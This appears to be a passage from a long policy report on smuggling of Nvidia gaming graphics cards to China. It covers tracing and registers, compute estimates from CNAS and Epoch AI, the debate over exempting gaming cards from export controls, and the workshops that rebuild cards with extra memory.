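Investigators also have to connect the declaration to a particular card. Tom's Hardware reports that the form has no space for the serial number, while Hardwareluxx says an exported card can be traced by its serial number. Both can be right if the shop records the number elsewhere, such as on the receipt. If it doesn't, the declaration proves that someone bought an RTX 5090, but not that it was the one found in Shenzhen.

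### The stolen cards in São Paulo

A theft in Brazil shows how serial numbers can help identify stolen cards. In September 2026, thieves took two pallets of RTX 5090s from São Paulo's Guarulhos airport. The cards, worth about $470,000, had just arrived from the United States. Police suspect two forklift operators and a third worker who allegedly cleared the goods in the warehouse system. Soon afterwards, a Brazilian television network found one of the cards, a Zotac model, listed for more than $6,000 on the online marketplace OLX. The seller had posted clear photographs of the serial number, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPUs from stolen $470,000 Nvidia RTX 5090 shipment at Brazil airport appear*.

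The number identified the card but not the seller. The listing disappeared, and Tom's Hardware reports no information on who posted it. At $6,000 per card, the shipment would have held nearly 80 cards, and the report describes only this one as recognised. If the seller had photographed the other side of the card, the listing would not have shown the number.

The journalists also had the advantage of investigating a theft, which had a victim, so somebody could supply the numbers of the missing cards. Nobody looking for diverted cards would have that advantage. An owner in Phoenix who sells an RTX 4090 to a collector has been paid and has no reason to report anything, so a register of diverted cards would have no natural source of entries.

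### Registers and notices of transfer

A register could cover every controlled card instead. The maker would enter the serial number, the shop would add the first buyer, and each owner would record the next. If agents then saw a card's number in a photograph from Shenzhen, they could look up its last recorded owner and question that person first.

Nobody runs an ownership register for gaming cards. The closest proposal is a 2025 suggestion by the Center for a New American Security that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) use its existing powers to require notice of exports, re-exports and ownership transfers of controlled AI chips. Its stated purpose is to track chips outside the United States. To cover a sale between two people in Arizona, BIS would have to extend the requirement to domestic sales and get gamers to comply.

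Car registration works because police can check the plates of cars on public roads, whereas a graphics card sits out of sight inside a computer in someone's home. Lawful owners who had heard of the duty to file a notice might do so, but a collector already exporting cards without a licence probably wouldn't. The register would still be of some use, because the last person to file could describe the buyer. But if that buyer had paid cash and given a false name, investigators could not trace the card any further.

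Even for data-centre chips, Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, consider it infeasible to follow every chip's paper trail through all its resellers. They propose tracing a random sample, but still rate document checks "low" for effectiveness because people can forge the papers. They rate thorough checks on a customer's identity and ownership "medium". These customer checks work before export but cannot monitor a chip afterwards.

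A register also fails if someone moves the serial-number labels, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did, or moves a die to a new board, which leaves the label behind on the old one.

### Duties on marketplaces

Online marketplaces can spot someone accumulating cards more easily than shops can, because one account may contact dozens of sellers. A gamer rarely needs twenty RTX 4090s, so repeated buying is a much better warning sign than anything a person writes on a form. The buyers these checks are meant to catch make up a larger share of repeat buyers than of all buyers, although repeat buyers also include used-PC dealers and small AI companies.

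American law requires few of these checks. The INFORM Consumers Act, in force since 2023, requires marketplaces to verify the identity of sellers who make at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue in a year. It counts only sales of new or unused goods, so it does not cover someone selling a used graphics card, and it does not require checks on buyers.

A new law could require marketplaces to report accounts that repeatedly seek controlled cards, or to ask for a serial number in each advert. Either requirement would reach some private second-hand sales. But when two people meet in a car park and pay in cash, Facebook has at most their messages, which may not show whether the buyer took the card. The buyer can also use several accounts or move the conversation to another app.

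### Rewards for informants

People who know a trader may be able to report information that no register contains. CNAS proposes rewards modelled on those of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties their information helps to collect. The SEC has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies penalties of between $7 billion and $22 billion. In April 2025, a bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill to create similar rewards for reporting export violations. CNAS also proposes letting private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty.

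The reward for reporting a one-card seller would be only $1,000 to $3,000 on a $10,000 penalty. The only other person involved in the sale may not know that the card went abroad. The SEC pays whistleblowers only when penalties exceed $1 million, and an export programme with the same threshold would rarely pay for reports about small traders.

Rewards for informants would be a greater threat to a full-time collector. Someone who exports 600 cards could face penalties large enough to make a reward worthwhile, and would meet hundreds of sellers while collecting them. The Hong Kong customer, a helper paid to carry cards or a former partner could all report the collector. Rewards may therefore be the best measure against traders who leave the fewest official records, if the programme accepts small cases.

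### Permits in transit countries

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for exporting US-made high-performance AI chips or moving them through the country. It also plans to make data centres declare how many graphics processors they import, but The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the requirement will cover only those under US export controls. The plan applies to data centres, so a private owner would have nothing to declare.

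The Malaysian government has trouble identifying even large importers. On 1 December 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He asked Washington for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. A list of Nvidia's data-centre customers would help officials track servers, but it would not include a traveller changing planes with a card in a suitcase.

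US law now covers more transactions in these countries than officials there are likely to police. The November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries also applies to advanced chips transferred within them, as Morrison Foerster expl
ains, and BIS counts a change of end user as a transfer. On a literal reading, a gamer in Kuala Lumpur who sells an RTX 5090 to a neighbour may now need a US licence unless an exception applies, although a gamer in Ohio does not. It is hard to imagine how anyone would discover the Malaysian sale.

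The United States is trying to give these governments more reason to enforce export controls. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, officials reviewing licence applications will consider how well the destination country enforces its own export controls and works with BIS. The Commerce Department may also consider import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia therefore has a strong reason to stop containers of servers, but much less reason to look for single cards.

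### Costs to lawful buyers

The checks mostly burden lawful customers. A retailer that scans driving licences and records where expensive computers are installed holds a list that burglars would want, and it must protect that list for as long as the records might be useful. TechRadar reported that some customers resented handing over personal details, while others accepted it because they hoped it would deter scalpers, people who buy scarce goods to resell at a higher price.

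The French writer Lautier objects in *RTX 5090 : les États-Unis traquent la contrebande de GPU jusqu'à la caisse* that networks moving cards by the container do not fill in forms at a shop in Tustin, so the forms record only well-off gamers. This objection is fair for container loads but less convincing for small traders, some of whom buy at shop counters.

A vague ban on buying for resale could also lead staff to treat customers unfairly. If they took a Chinese surname or accent as a warning sign, they would mostly refuse lawful customers, for the same reason that most flags in the example were wrong. They would also miss any diverter who sent a friend without either.

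Checks at one shop move some trade elsewhere. A refused buyer can try another chain, a private seller or another country. The collectors who tour the western states buying used cards were never Micro Center's customers, so its form hardly affects them, except by reducing the number of new cards that later reach the second-hand market.

### What the checks can still achieve

Avellar and Grunewald argue that a verification check people can evade may still be worth having if it makes evasion less attractive, and this applies well to casual diversion. An organiser who pays someone $300 to sign for an RTX 5090 loses about a sixth of the best margin available in November 2026. The organiser also needs more helpers, each of whom has shown ID and could later give evidence. Purchase limits therefore take away some of the protection a small trader gets from working alone.

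The form probably has its greatest effect on people who did not know the rule. Someone who would unknowingly have broken it by posting a card to Hong Kong has now read, in capital letters, that the card must not leave the country. A shop can give that warning without scanning a licence or keeping a file, with little effect on anyone's privacy.

False answers that get a buyer past a check can also become evidence later. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Earthmade indictment alleges that Greg Lui and others gave chip manufacturers papers naming end users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. If the allegation is true, the papers did not stop the sales, but prosecutors can now compare them with the shipping records to argue that the defendants meant to deceive.

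## How much computing power small-scale trade can move

Shops and customs officers miss small traders, and how much this matters depends on how much computing power those traders move. Nobody has measured that amount. The best-known estimates of chip smuggling to China are based on evidence about data-centre chips and exclude gaming cards, but they still provide a scale for comparison with the card trade.

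### The CNAS estimate

In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. It produced these figures with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and records the spread of results.

The CNAS simulation models two routes. In the first, vendors in China sell chips that shell companies have bought from resellers abroad, so the total is the number of vendors multiplied by what each sells. Journalists counted about 70 vendors advertising online in mid-2024, and CNAS used a range of 38 to 150, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. In the second route, companies posing as cloud providers in South and Southeast Asia each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and send 40% to 99% of them on to China. CNAS gave a 75% chance that only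 the first route was in large-scale use, a 20% chance that both were, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong.

The result depends heavily on how many chips each vendor sells, and the evidence for that is thin. News reports suggested an average of about 200 a year, at which 70 vendors would sell 14,000. CNAS allowed for much higher sales because journalists had also found single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips. The logarithmic midpoints of its ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,565 chips per vendor a year, or roughly 118,000 chips in total.

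### What the 132 listings were for

CNAS found 132 listings on Baidu Tieba, JD.com and Taobao, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. None were for gaming cards, because CNAS searched only for Nvidia's H100 and H200, which are also sold as cards for servers.

Server sellers who mentioned their stock claimed about 1,200 chips on average, compared with 400 for card sellers, and CNAS put the implied total at around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Multiplying each average by the number of listings of that type and adding the results gives 98,400, so CNAS seems to have assumed that sellers who gave no figure had as much stock as those who did. CNAS also thought some listings were probably fake.

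A similar search for gaming cards would be harder to interpret. Researchers would have to separate listings for the RTX 5090 from those for the legal D models, and dealers with stock from gamers selling one old card.

### Epoch AI's two methods

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

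Epoch AI's first method starts with the 282,000 H100-equivalents in known cases and reduces that figure to account for doubtful allegations. It then scales the result up, assuming that only about a quarter of smuggling has come to light. Epoch AI based that rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second method multiplies the number of vendors by sales per vendor, as CNAS did, and adds an allowance for chips that bypass the vendors. The median estimates were 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, respectively.

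That agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because the second method reuses CNAS's ranges with some changes. ChinaTalk's April 2025 estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents also builds on the CNAS figure for 2024.

Epoch AI's list of cases includes only data-centre chips. ALX Solutions, the El Monte company, appears on it as about 1,600 H100s, although prosecutors say it also exported RTX 4090s. Two cases, Super Micro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for 252,000 of the 282,000. If small card traders are detected less than a quarter of the time, which seems likely, scaling up from such cases would miss most of their trade even if the list included gaming cards.

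In September 2026 Epoch AI added evidence from customs records, summarised in its *Geopolitics of AI*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling by freight, but it is not evidence about cards carried in luggage, because neither country records undeclared cards. In October Epoch AI used similar records to estimate that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in China, including chips made there.

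### A thousand RTX 5090s

Analysts convert a chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. For the RTX 5090, dividing its total processing performance (TPP) by the H100's gives the same answer. The fastest version of the H100 has a TPP of 15,832, based on Nvidia's listed rate of 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. The RTX 5090 has a TPP of 6,704.

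6,704 ÷ 15,832 = 0.423

A thousand RTX 5090s therefore have about as much computing power, on paper, as 423 H100s, and moving them two at a time takes 500 trips. Each trip carries the equivalent of 0.85 of an H100, less than half of what the student brought from Singapore in his suitcase. The table converts some larger quantities from Epoch AI's report into gaming cards.

| | H100-equivalents | Same power in RTX 5090s | Two-card trips |
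|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand RTX 5090s | 423 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Alan Hao Hsu's company | 1,776 | 4,200 | 2,100 |
| Super Micro (alleged) | 141,000 | 333,000 | 167,000 |
| All smuggling to the end of 2025 (median) | 660,000 | 1.56 million | 779,000 |

Hand-carrying could not have supplied anything close to the amount in the last row, because couriers would have had to make more than a thousand two-card trips every day for two years.

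Small-scale trade could supply a smaller share. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of China's computing power, the total is about 2 million, and 1% of that is equivalent to 47,000 RTX 5090s. Couriers carrying two cards per trip could bring those in over a year with 65 trips a day. Hundreds of thousands of people cross between Hong Kong and the mainland daily, so 65 of them with graphics cards would hardly stand out. Buying the cards would be harder, as they would cost about $350 million at the Shenzhen price of mid-November 2026.

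Collectors of second-hand cards would add less. An RTX 4090 counts as 0.33 of an H100, so if a hundred collectors each exported 200 cards in a year (invented figures), they would move about 6,700 H100-equivalents, or 1.4% of the 480,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in 2025.

CNAS seems to have been willing to let flows of this size go unreported. Its draft rule on reporting transfers of controlled chips applies only to more than 100 items in any three months. Someone could send 400 RTX 5090s abroad in a year, equivalent in computing power to 169 H100s, without having to report them under that rule, though they would still need a licence.

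### Training large models

A thousand RTX 5090s match 423 H100s only if both chips reach their peak rate, and in training the RTX 5090 usually can't. Training programs normally add up the results of multiplications as 32-bit numbers to limit rounding errors. Nvidia's specifications list the RTX 5090 at 838 trillion 8-bit operations per second when it adds up the results in 16 bits, but only 419 trillion in 32 bits. The H100 doesn't slow down when it uses 32 bits. At the 32-bit rate, a thousand RTX 5090s match 212 H100s.

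Memory is a further difficulty, because each gaming card can hold less of a model than an H100 can. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, for the parameter, its correction and running averages of past corrections. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1,120 GB, which takes at least 35 RTX 5090s with 32 GB each, or 14 H100s with 80 GB each. The gaming cards have about as much memory as the H100s in proportion to their computing power, but they split the model into 35 pieces instead of 14, and cards holding different pieces must keep exchanging results.

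Gaming cards exchange data with each other much more slowly than data-center cards do. An H100 can send 450 GB/s to the others in its server over Nvidia's own links, while an RTX 5090 sends at most 64 GB/s through the slot that connects it to the computer. Suppose each card trains its own copy of a small model with 1 billion parameters, and the cards average their corrections after every step. Each card has to send about 4 GB per step, which takes 63 milliseconds on the gaming cards and 9 on the H100s, and a training run has many thousands of steps. Splitting one large model between cards causes even more delay, because they may have to exchange data several times within each layer of the model.

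These limits make the cards inefficient for training large models, though not useless. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that data-centre chips would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025, and five times as fast by 2035. At the 2025 ratio, a thousand gaming cards would match about 330 data-centre chips. The estimate predates GPT-5. It also assumes a substantial engineering effort to deal with drivers, card sizes and the lack of manufacturer support, so a buyer without good engineers would probably get less from the cards.

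### Running models and adjusting small ones

Running a trained model takes much less memory than training it. At 4 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes 35 GB, so two RTX 5090s can hold it with room for working space. A smaller model fits on one card, which needs no link to another.

The H100-equivalent may understate what a gaming card can do for some of this work. When a chip generates text for one user, it has to read the whole model from memory for every word or part of a word, so memory bandwidth usually limits its speed. The RTX 5090 reads 1,792 GB/s and the H100 about 3,350 GB/s, so by bandwidth the RTX 5090 equals 0.53 of an H100 instead of 0.42. The H100's advantage grows when it serves many users at once, because its larger memory has room for more conversations.

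A model processes the user's prompt before it generates anything. This stage, called prefill, depends more on arithmetic than generation does. UDN's *FT：陸企狂訂逾百萬顆NVIDIA遊戲與工作站晶片 補AI晶片缺口* relays a Financial Times report that Chinese companies use gaming and workstation cards for prefill and chips such as Huawei's Ascend 910C for harder work.

Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with new examples, is also feasible with a small number of cards. Some methods leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, which avoids most of the 16 bytes of memory per parameter that full training requires.

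A university department can do a lot with a few such cards. Vinci Chow said most researchers want one or two processors, which one courier can carry. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. They paid $1.7 million, or about $30,000 per chip, so most were probably data-centre chips. If all were H100s, 132 RTX 5090s would match their theoretical computing power, and couriers could bring those in two at a time with 66 trips. C4ADS thinks the true number of chips is almost certainly higher, since it could count only those named in the documents.

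How much small-scale trade matters therefore depends on the buyer. The cards carried on sixty-six trips would not noticeably increase China's total computing power, but they could equip dozens of laboratories.

### Thousands of cards a day?

In October 2026 the Hong Kong site HKEPC published a video of a Chinese workshop moving the dies and memory of RTX 5090s onto server boards. Tom's Hardware wrote that workshops were "probably" converting thousands of the cards every day. If they kept that up for a year, even at 2,000 a day, they would convert 730,000 cards.

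The remark is a journalist's guess and isn't based on a count. CafeF's *Hàng trăm card RTX 5090 bị tháo lấy chip* describes hundreds of cards in the video, and Playtech's *Mii de plăci video Nvidia RTX 5090, dezmembrate în fabrici din China* notes that nobody knows how many were converted, where they came from or where they went. The guess would be correct if ten workshops each converted a few hundred cards a day, but the number of such workshops is also unknown.

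An older Financial Times report, relayed in China Economic Review's *Chinese companies are repurposing chips for AI*, was better sourced. Two factory managers and two chip buyers told the newspaper that workshops were stripping thousands of gaming cards a month. The table counts "thousands" as 2,000, the lowest number that fits the word, and counts every card as an RTX 5090.

| Rate | Cards in a year | H100-equivalents | Two-card trips needed per day |
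|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 a month | 24,000 | 10,200 | 33 |
| 2,000 a day | 730,000 | 309,000 | 1,000 |

The higher rate would not require an impossible amount of labour. The Zhengzhou shop took two hours to rebuild an RTX 4090, and at that pace 500 people working eight-hour shifts could convert 2,000 cards a day.

Supply is a bigger obstacle. Nvidia does not publish how many RTX 5090s it makes. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs* cites a Financial Times finding that Chinese companies bought just over a million such processors in a year, mostly the RTX Pro 6000D, the RTX Pro 5000 and the RTX 5090. No source splits the total by model. Converting 2,000 RTX 5090s a day would require 730,000 cards a year, nearly three-quarters of that total. The article also describes the processors as complying with US export rules. The full RTX 5090 complies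 only under a licence or exception, so some of the "5090s" may have been D models.

Cost is another way to check the figure of 730,000 cards a year. Even at the early October price of $4,500 in Shenzhen, that many cards would cost $3.3 billion a year, about as much as the gap Epoch AI found in two years of server trade with Malaysia. The supply would also have had to continue while shops in the United States had almost no cards and Nvidia acknowledged that its supply chain was under strain.

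Workshops may well have converted thousands of cards in a day during the October rush. They seem unlikely to have kept up that rate for a whole year, though the available figures don't rule it out. Either way, a thousand couriers a day could hardly have supplied that many cards unnoticed, so most would have had to arrive by freight or come from factories in China.

### The case for exempting gaming cards

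Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that a future international agreement on AI chips could probably leave gaming cards out. They propose fitting data-centre chips with a secure processor that can prove how their owners use them, or enforce rules on that use. Their case for exempting gaming cards runs roughly as follows:

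1. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would quickly notice a state or large company using gaming cards on a large scale.
2. There are probably too few gaming cards for anyone to stockpile enough, and a buyer who took a large share of the supply would be conspicuous.
3. Small groups could still get enough cards to run or fine-tune models, but they would not have the parameters of the most powerful ones, because the secure chips would protect them.
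4. Restricting new cards would therefore bring too little security to justify the cost to trade and to ordinary buyers.

The argument holds even if gaming cards are cheap for their computing power. Aarne and Petrie accept that they are arguably better value than data-centre chips, and IAPS estimates that they offer three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. Rising prices have since reduced that advantage. In mid-2025 an RTX 5090 bought in Shenzhen cost about $6,500 per H100-equivalent, but by mid-November 2026 the same computing power cost $17,700. Epoch AI values an H100 at about $25,000 in its cases, before any smuggler's mark-up.

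Aarne and Petrie also make the exemption conditional on reasonable efforts to make gaming cards less useful in clusters and to stop any one buyer from hoarding them. If necessary, inspectors could ask distributors to prove that a random sample of cards had gone to ordinary consumers.

### The case against

IAPS is more concerned about large-scale stockpiling. Its simulations suggest that a well-funded Chinese effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years. That would be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model using as much computing power as IAPS expected GPT-5 to need. Better policy and enforcement could cut the number of cards to about a third.

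Those totals rely mainly on legal imports. Smuggling is included only in the scenario where enforcement improves, and IAPS considers the scenario with the largest purchases implausible because the United States would react to them. Even the simulated stockpiles would probably have no more than a fifth of the computing power of China's own chips. IAPS recommends continuing to treat gaming cards differently from data-centre chips for now, but refusing licence exceptions for future cards well suited to large AI workloads.

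The workshops weaken the first two steps of the case for exemption. Many owners sell one card each, and the cards become conspicuous only when a workshop in China gathers them. CNAS reports that Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments restrict BIS investigations there. Aarne and Petrie are writing about a future agreement in which China has accepted inspections, so their argument could be right in that setting but a poor guide to today's export controls.

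Their third step also has a weakness. Anyone can download the parameters of capable models such as DeepSeek's, so a small group does not need to steal a model to run or adjust it. To defend the exemption, Aarne and Petrie would have to show that what people can do with freely available models and a few dozen cards is not dangerous enough to matter, or that ordinary policing can deal with it.

Opponents of an exemption need evidence about where converted cards go. If workshops sell them in batches of tens to hundreds to small customers, stockpiling is not the problem, however many cards they convert. If a few companies buy most of them, there could be large clusters that nobody has counted. Order books from several workshops would be better evidence of who buys the cards than another video.

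How much diverted gaming cards matter also depends on what buyers can get legally. According to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, Chinese customers have ordered more than 6 million RTX PRO 5500s, an export-compliant workstation card that they want mainly for running models. If Nvidia filled those orders, diverted gaming cards would hardly matter to large companies. But one source said that buyers might receive only 5% to 10% of what they ordered, which would give some of them a reason to look elsewhere. When the United States restricted Nvidia's H20 in 2025, AI companies rushed to stockpile the RTX 5090 series as a possible substitute, according to Cao's (2025) South China Morning Post article, *Nvidia’s consumer graphics cards see price hikes in China*.

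## How gaming cards are rebuilt with more memory

Companies that buy gaming cards for AI work often want them altered. Chinese workshops refit the cards for servers, move their dies to new boards and add VRAM. Only the extra VRAM lets a card hold a larger AI model, though news reports tend to describe all three changes as one "modification".

### Making a card fit a server

A big gaming card can take up four expansion slots, mostly because of its cooler. A card with a blower needs only two, so a server with eight slots can hold four cards instead of two.

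A gaming card may need a new board as well as a new cooler, because its power socket can be in an awkward place for a server. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* describes a production line where robotic arms and soldering machines move the die and memory of each RTX 5090 to a slim board with the socket at the end. The finished card works as it did before and still has 32 GB.

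Factories were doing the same with the RTX 4090 in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* relays a forum user's account of visiting one of them, which had reportedly received its cards before the US controls took effect. If so, nobody had diverted them. The factories sold the empty boards and coolers second-hand, sometimes for less than $50, and some later buyers apparently passed them off as complete cards. Tom's Hardware describes a repairer who says his shop regularly receives RTX 4090s with no die or memory.

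Nvidia's licence for its gaming-card drivers has banned use in data centres since late 2017, as TechRadar's *RTX 5090s are going for as much as $9000* notes. The ban is a contract term, so breaking it does not violate the export rules. However, the ban may help Nvidia argue that it doesn't market these cards for data centres, a condition of the consumer exemption.

### Two ways to double the memory

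A die exchanges data with its memory over channels, which are groups of 32 wires. The RTX 4090 has 12 channels, with one 2 GB chip on each. Two formulas show what a workshop can and cannot change:

capacity = channels × chips per channel × capacity of each chip

bandwidth = channels × 32 × data rate per wire ÷ 8

The RTX 4090's GPU has 12 memory interfaces, each connected to one 2 GB chip, so the card has 12 × 1 × 2 = 24 GB of memory. Each interface has 32 data wires, and each wire carries 21 gigabits per second. The total bandwidth is therefore 12 × 32 × 21 = 8,064 gigabits per second, or 1,008 GB/s.

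A workshop can put a second memory chip on each channel or replace the existing chips with higher-capacity ones. Either change gives the card more memory, but bandwidth stays the same because the number of channels doesn't change. Arithmetic speed also stays the same, because it depends on the die's cores and clock speed.

Putting two chips on each channel requires a "clamshell" board, which has memory on both sides. The two chips share the channel and use 16 wires each, as Hardwareluxx's *Modding der GeForce RTX 4080* explains. The RTX 4090's original board has room for only 12 memory chips, so the workshop has to move the die to a board with room for 24.

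Larger memory chips can go on a card's original board, if a manufacturer makes them. A shop in Saitama, Japan, replaces the 1 GB chips on the RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card from 2018, with 2 GB ones. The shop charges $282 to raise the card from 11 GB to 22 GB, and the memory bandwidth stays at 616 GB/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese repair shop sells GPU VRAM upgrades for $25 per GB*.

Chinese workshops probably raise the RTX 4080 from 16 GB to 32 GB by putting 2 GB chips on both sides of a new board. A Russian report, *На рынке появились модифицированные GeForce RTX 4080 с 32 ГБ видеопамяти* (2026), says that they use larger chips for this card too. That is almost certainly wrong, because the card uses GDDR6X memory and, as Hardwareluxx points out, nobody makes 4 GB GDDR6X chips.

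The table uses the capacity formula to calculate the theoretical maximum memory of several cards, assuming the largest chips on sale for each (2 GB for the older cards, 3 GB for the RTX 5090 series).

| Card | Channels | As sold | Chips on both sides | Larger chips | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | 11 | 11 GB | 22 GB | 22 GB | 44 GB |
| RTX 4080 | 8 | 16 GB | 32 GB | – | – |
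| RTX 4090 and 4090D | 12 | 24 GB | 48 GB | – | – |
| RTX 5090D V2 | 12 | 24 GB | 48 GB | 36 GB | 72 GB |
| RTX 5090 | 16 | 32 GB | 64 GB | 48 GB | 96 GB |

Nvidia uses the same methods in its professional cards. The RTX 6000D, a workstation card for China, has 84 GB of memory in 28 chips of 3 GB each, mounted on both sides of the board, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new RTX 6000D appears in teardown*. Nvidia builds its gaming and professional cards from the same die designs, so a gaming die can usually work with much more memory than the card is sold with.

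### The firmware check

A rebuilt card needs compatible firmware as well as extra memory soldered to the board. Tom's Hardware explains that each die carries an identifying code, and the card checks at start-up that the firmware matches it. Nvidia also digitally signs its firmware so its drivers can detect altered versions.

Modders have got rebuilt cards past these checks using material leaked from Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* cites a Russian YouTuber who traces the method to a breach in which hackers obtained Nvidia's internal tools. Maruccia, in *Modders are upgrading Nvidia RTX 5080 cards to 32GB of VRAM*, dates the breach to 2022. PC Gamer's *Upgrading an RTX 4090 to 48 GB of VRAM is (slightly) easier* attributes the method to a leaked version of the firmware instead. Modders could have used both the tools and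 the firmware, but none of these accounts comes from Nvidia.

Repairers found a way to switch off faulty memory channels on the RTX 20 series, so that broken cards could work again with less memory. This led to unusual cards such as an RTX 3090 with 20 GB instead of 24 GB. Modders later realised that they could also increase a card's memory.

A workshop with a suitable board, enough memory and a skilled technician still cannot sell a 48 GB card without firmware that the card accepts. This probably explains why the RTX 4090 with doubled memory is common while versions of the RTX 5090 with extra memory remain doubtful. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* mentioned a rumour that firmware for the RTX 5090 had leaked some months earlier. Nobody appears to have confirmed the leak.

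### The price of a 48 GB RTX 4090

In late 2025, Chinese sellers offered a kit, priced at about $142, for rebuilding an RTX 4090. It contained a blower cooler and a new board with most of the small components in place. The price excluded labour, tools and the most expensive parts, which were the donor card, with its die and 12 memory chips, and 12 more memory chips at $24 each.

The kit and extra chips cost $430. Tom's Hardware added the RTX 4090's original list price of $1,599, for a total of $2,029, and compared this with a selling price of about $3,320 in China. Few people could still find the card at list price by then. VIK-on, the Russian technician whose work the article describes, paid 180,000 roubles for his. According to PC Gamer, the board and cooler cost another 15,000 roubles and the memory would have cost 24,000, for a total of about $2,583. VIK-on took the extra chips from broken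 cards, but a seller in China who paid these prices for all the parts would have had about $740 left for labour and profit, compared with $1,290 on Tom's Hardware's figures.

| Rebuilt card | Price | Place and date |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090D, 48 GB | $2,500 | China, 2024 |
| RTX 4090, 48 GB | $2,800 | Zhengzhou, mid-2025 |
| RTX 4090, 48 GB | $3,320 | China, late 2025 |
| RTX 4090, 48 GB | $4,400 | Russia, 2025 |
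| RTX 4080, 32 GB | $1,480 | Goofish, summer 2026 |
| RTX 2080 Ti, 22 GB | $428 | Japan, August 2026 |

These prices are low next to those of Nvidia's professional cards, though they look high for second-hand gaming dies. TweakTown's *Chinese AI, cloud firms add VRAM to RTX 40 series GPUs* reports that in 2024 the rebuilt RTX 4090D cost $2,500, while Nvidia's own 48 GB workstation card, the RTX 6000 Ada, cost $7,000. That gap is large enough to support this business even without export controls.

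American owners can now have their cards converted in the US. *Владельцам RTX 4090 предлагают увеличить память с 24 до 48 ГБ* (2026) reported in December that GPU Lab, a company in Michigan, would convert a customer's RTX 4090 to 48 GB for $1,700, about four times what the parts cost a year earlier. The conversion is legal and doesn't change the US licence needed to export the card to China.

### Models that need more than 24 GB

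Hardware Corner's *First Teardown* lists how much memory AI models need when stored at roughly 4 bits per parameter. A model with 32 billion parameters takes 19.1 GB, which fits in the 24 GB of an ordinary RTX 4090. Models with 65 to 72 billion parameters take about 37 to 39 GB, which is too much for that card but fits in 48 GB with at least 9 GB left for working space.

A larger language model runs more slowly on a rebuilt card because the card has to read the whole model for each word, and the rebuild does not change its bandwidth. At 1,008 GB/s, the card can read a 19.1 GB model 53 times a second, but a 38.9 GB model only 26 times.

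An ordinary RTX 4090 would run the larger model far more slowly, since about 15 GB of it would have to stay in the computer's main memory. Fetching that part through the card's slot, at about 32 GB/s, takes nearly half a second for each word, which limits the speed to about two words a second. Programs can run faster by letting the computer's main processor handle that part, but they are still much slower than when the whole model fits on the card.

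A buyer could also split the model between two ordinary RTX 4090s, which together have twice the arithmetic speed of one rebuilt card. But a buyer who mainly needs enough memory to hold the model can use one rebuilt card, which requires one die instead of two. Traders then have to get only half as many cards into China, a reduction that a count in H100-equivalents would not show.

### Heat, noise and failures

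The Russian YouTube channel Мой Компьютер (My Computer) took apart a 48 GB RTX 4090 and ran a half-hour graphics test on it. The GPU die ran at a steady 2.7 GHz and 70°C, and the memory reached 86°C. The blower fan was very loud, at 65 decibels. According to Hardware Corner, the memory chips looked new and had matching dates, but the die may have come from a used card.

The test is good evidence that one such card worked. It is weak evidence of how long these cards last, because it was short and covered a single card, which the channel got from the shop selling it. GPU Lab in Michigan says it tests each card for 48 hours, including under AI workloads, and that the memory stays below 85°C. This testing is more thorough, but the company is describing its own product. There are no public figures on how many rebuilt cards fail within a year.

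GPU Lab lists the card's bandwidth as 900 GB/s and calls it unchanged, but Nvidia lists 1,008 GB/s for the RTX 4090. GPU Lab either rounded carelessly or runs the memory about 11% slower, which might make two chips per channel more reliable. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 modded with 48GB VRAM sells for $3400* includes a software readout of just over 1,000 GB/s for another rebuilt card.

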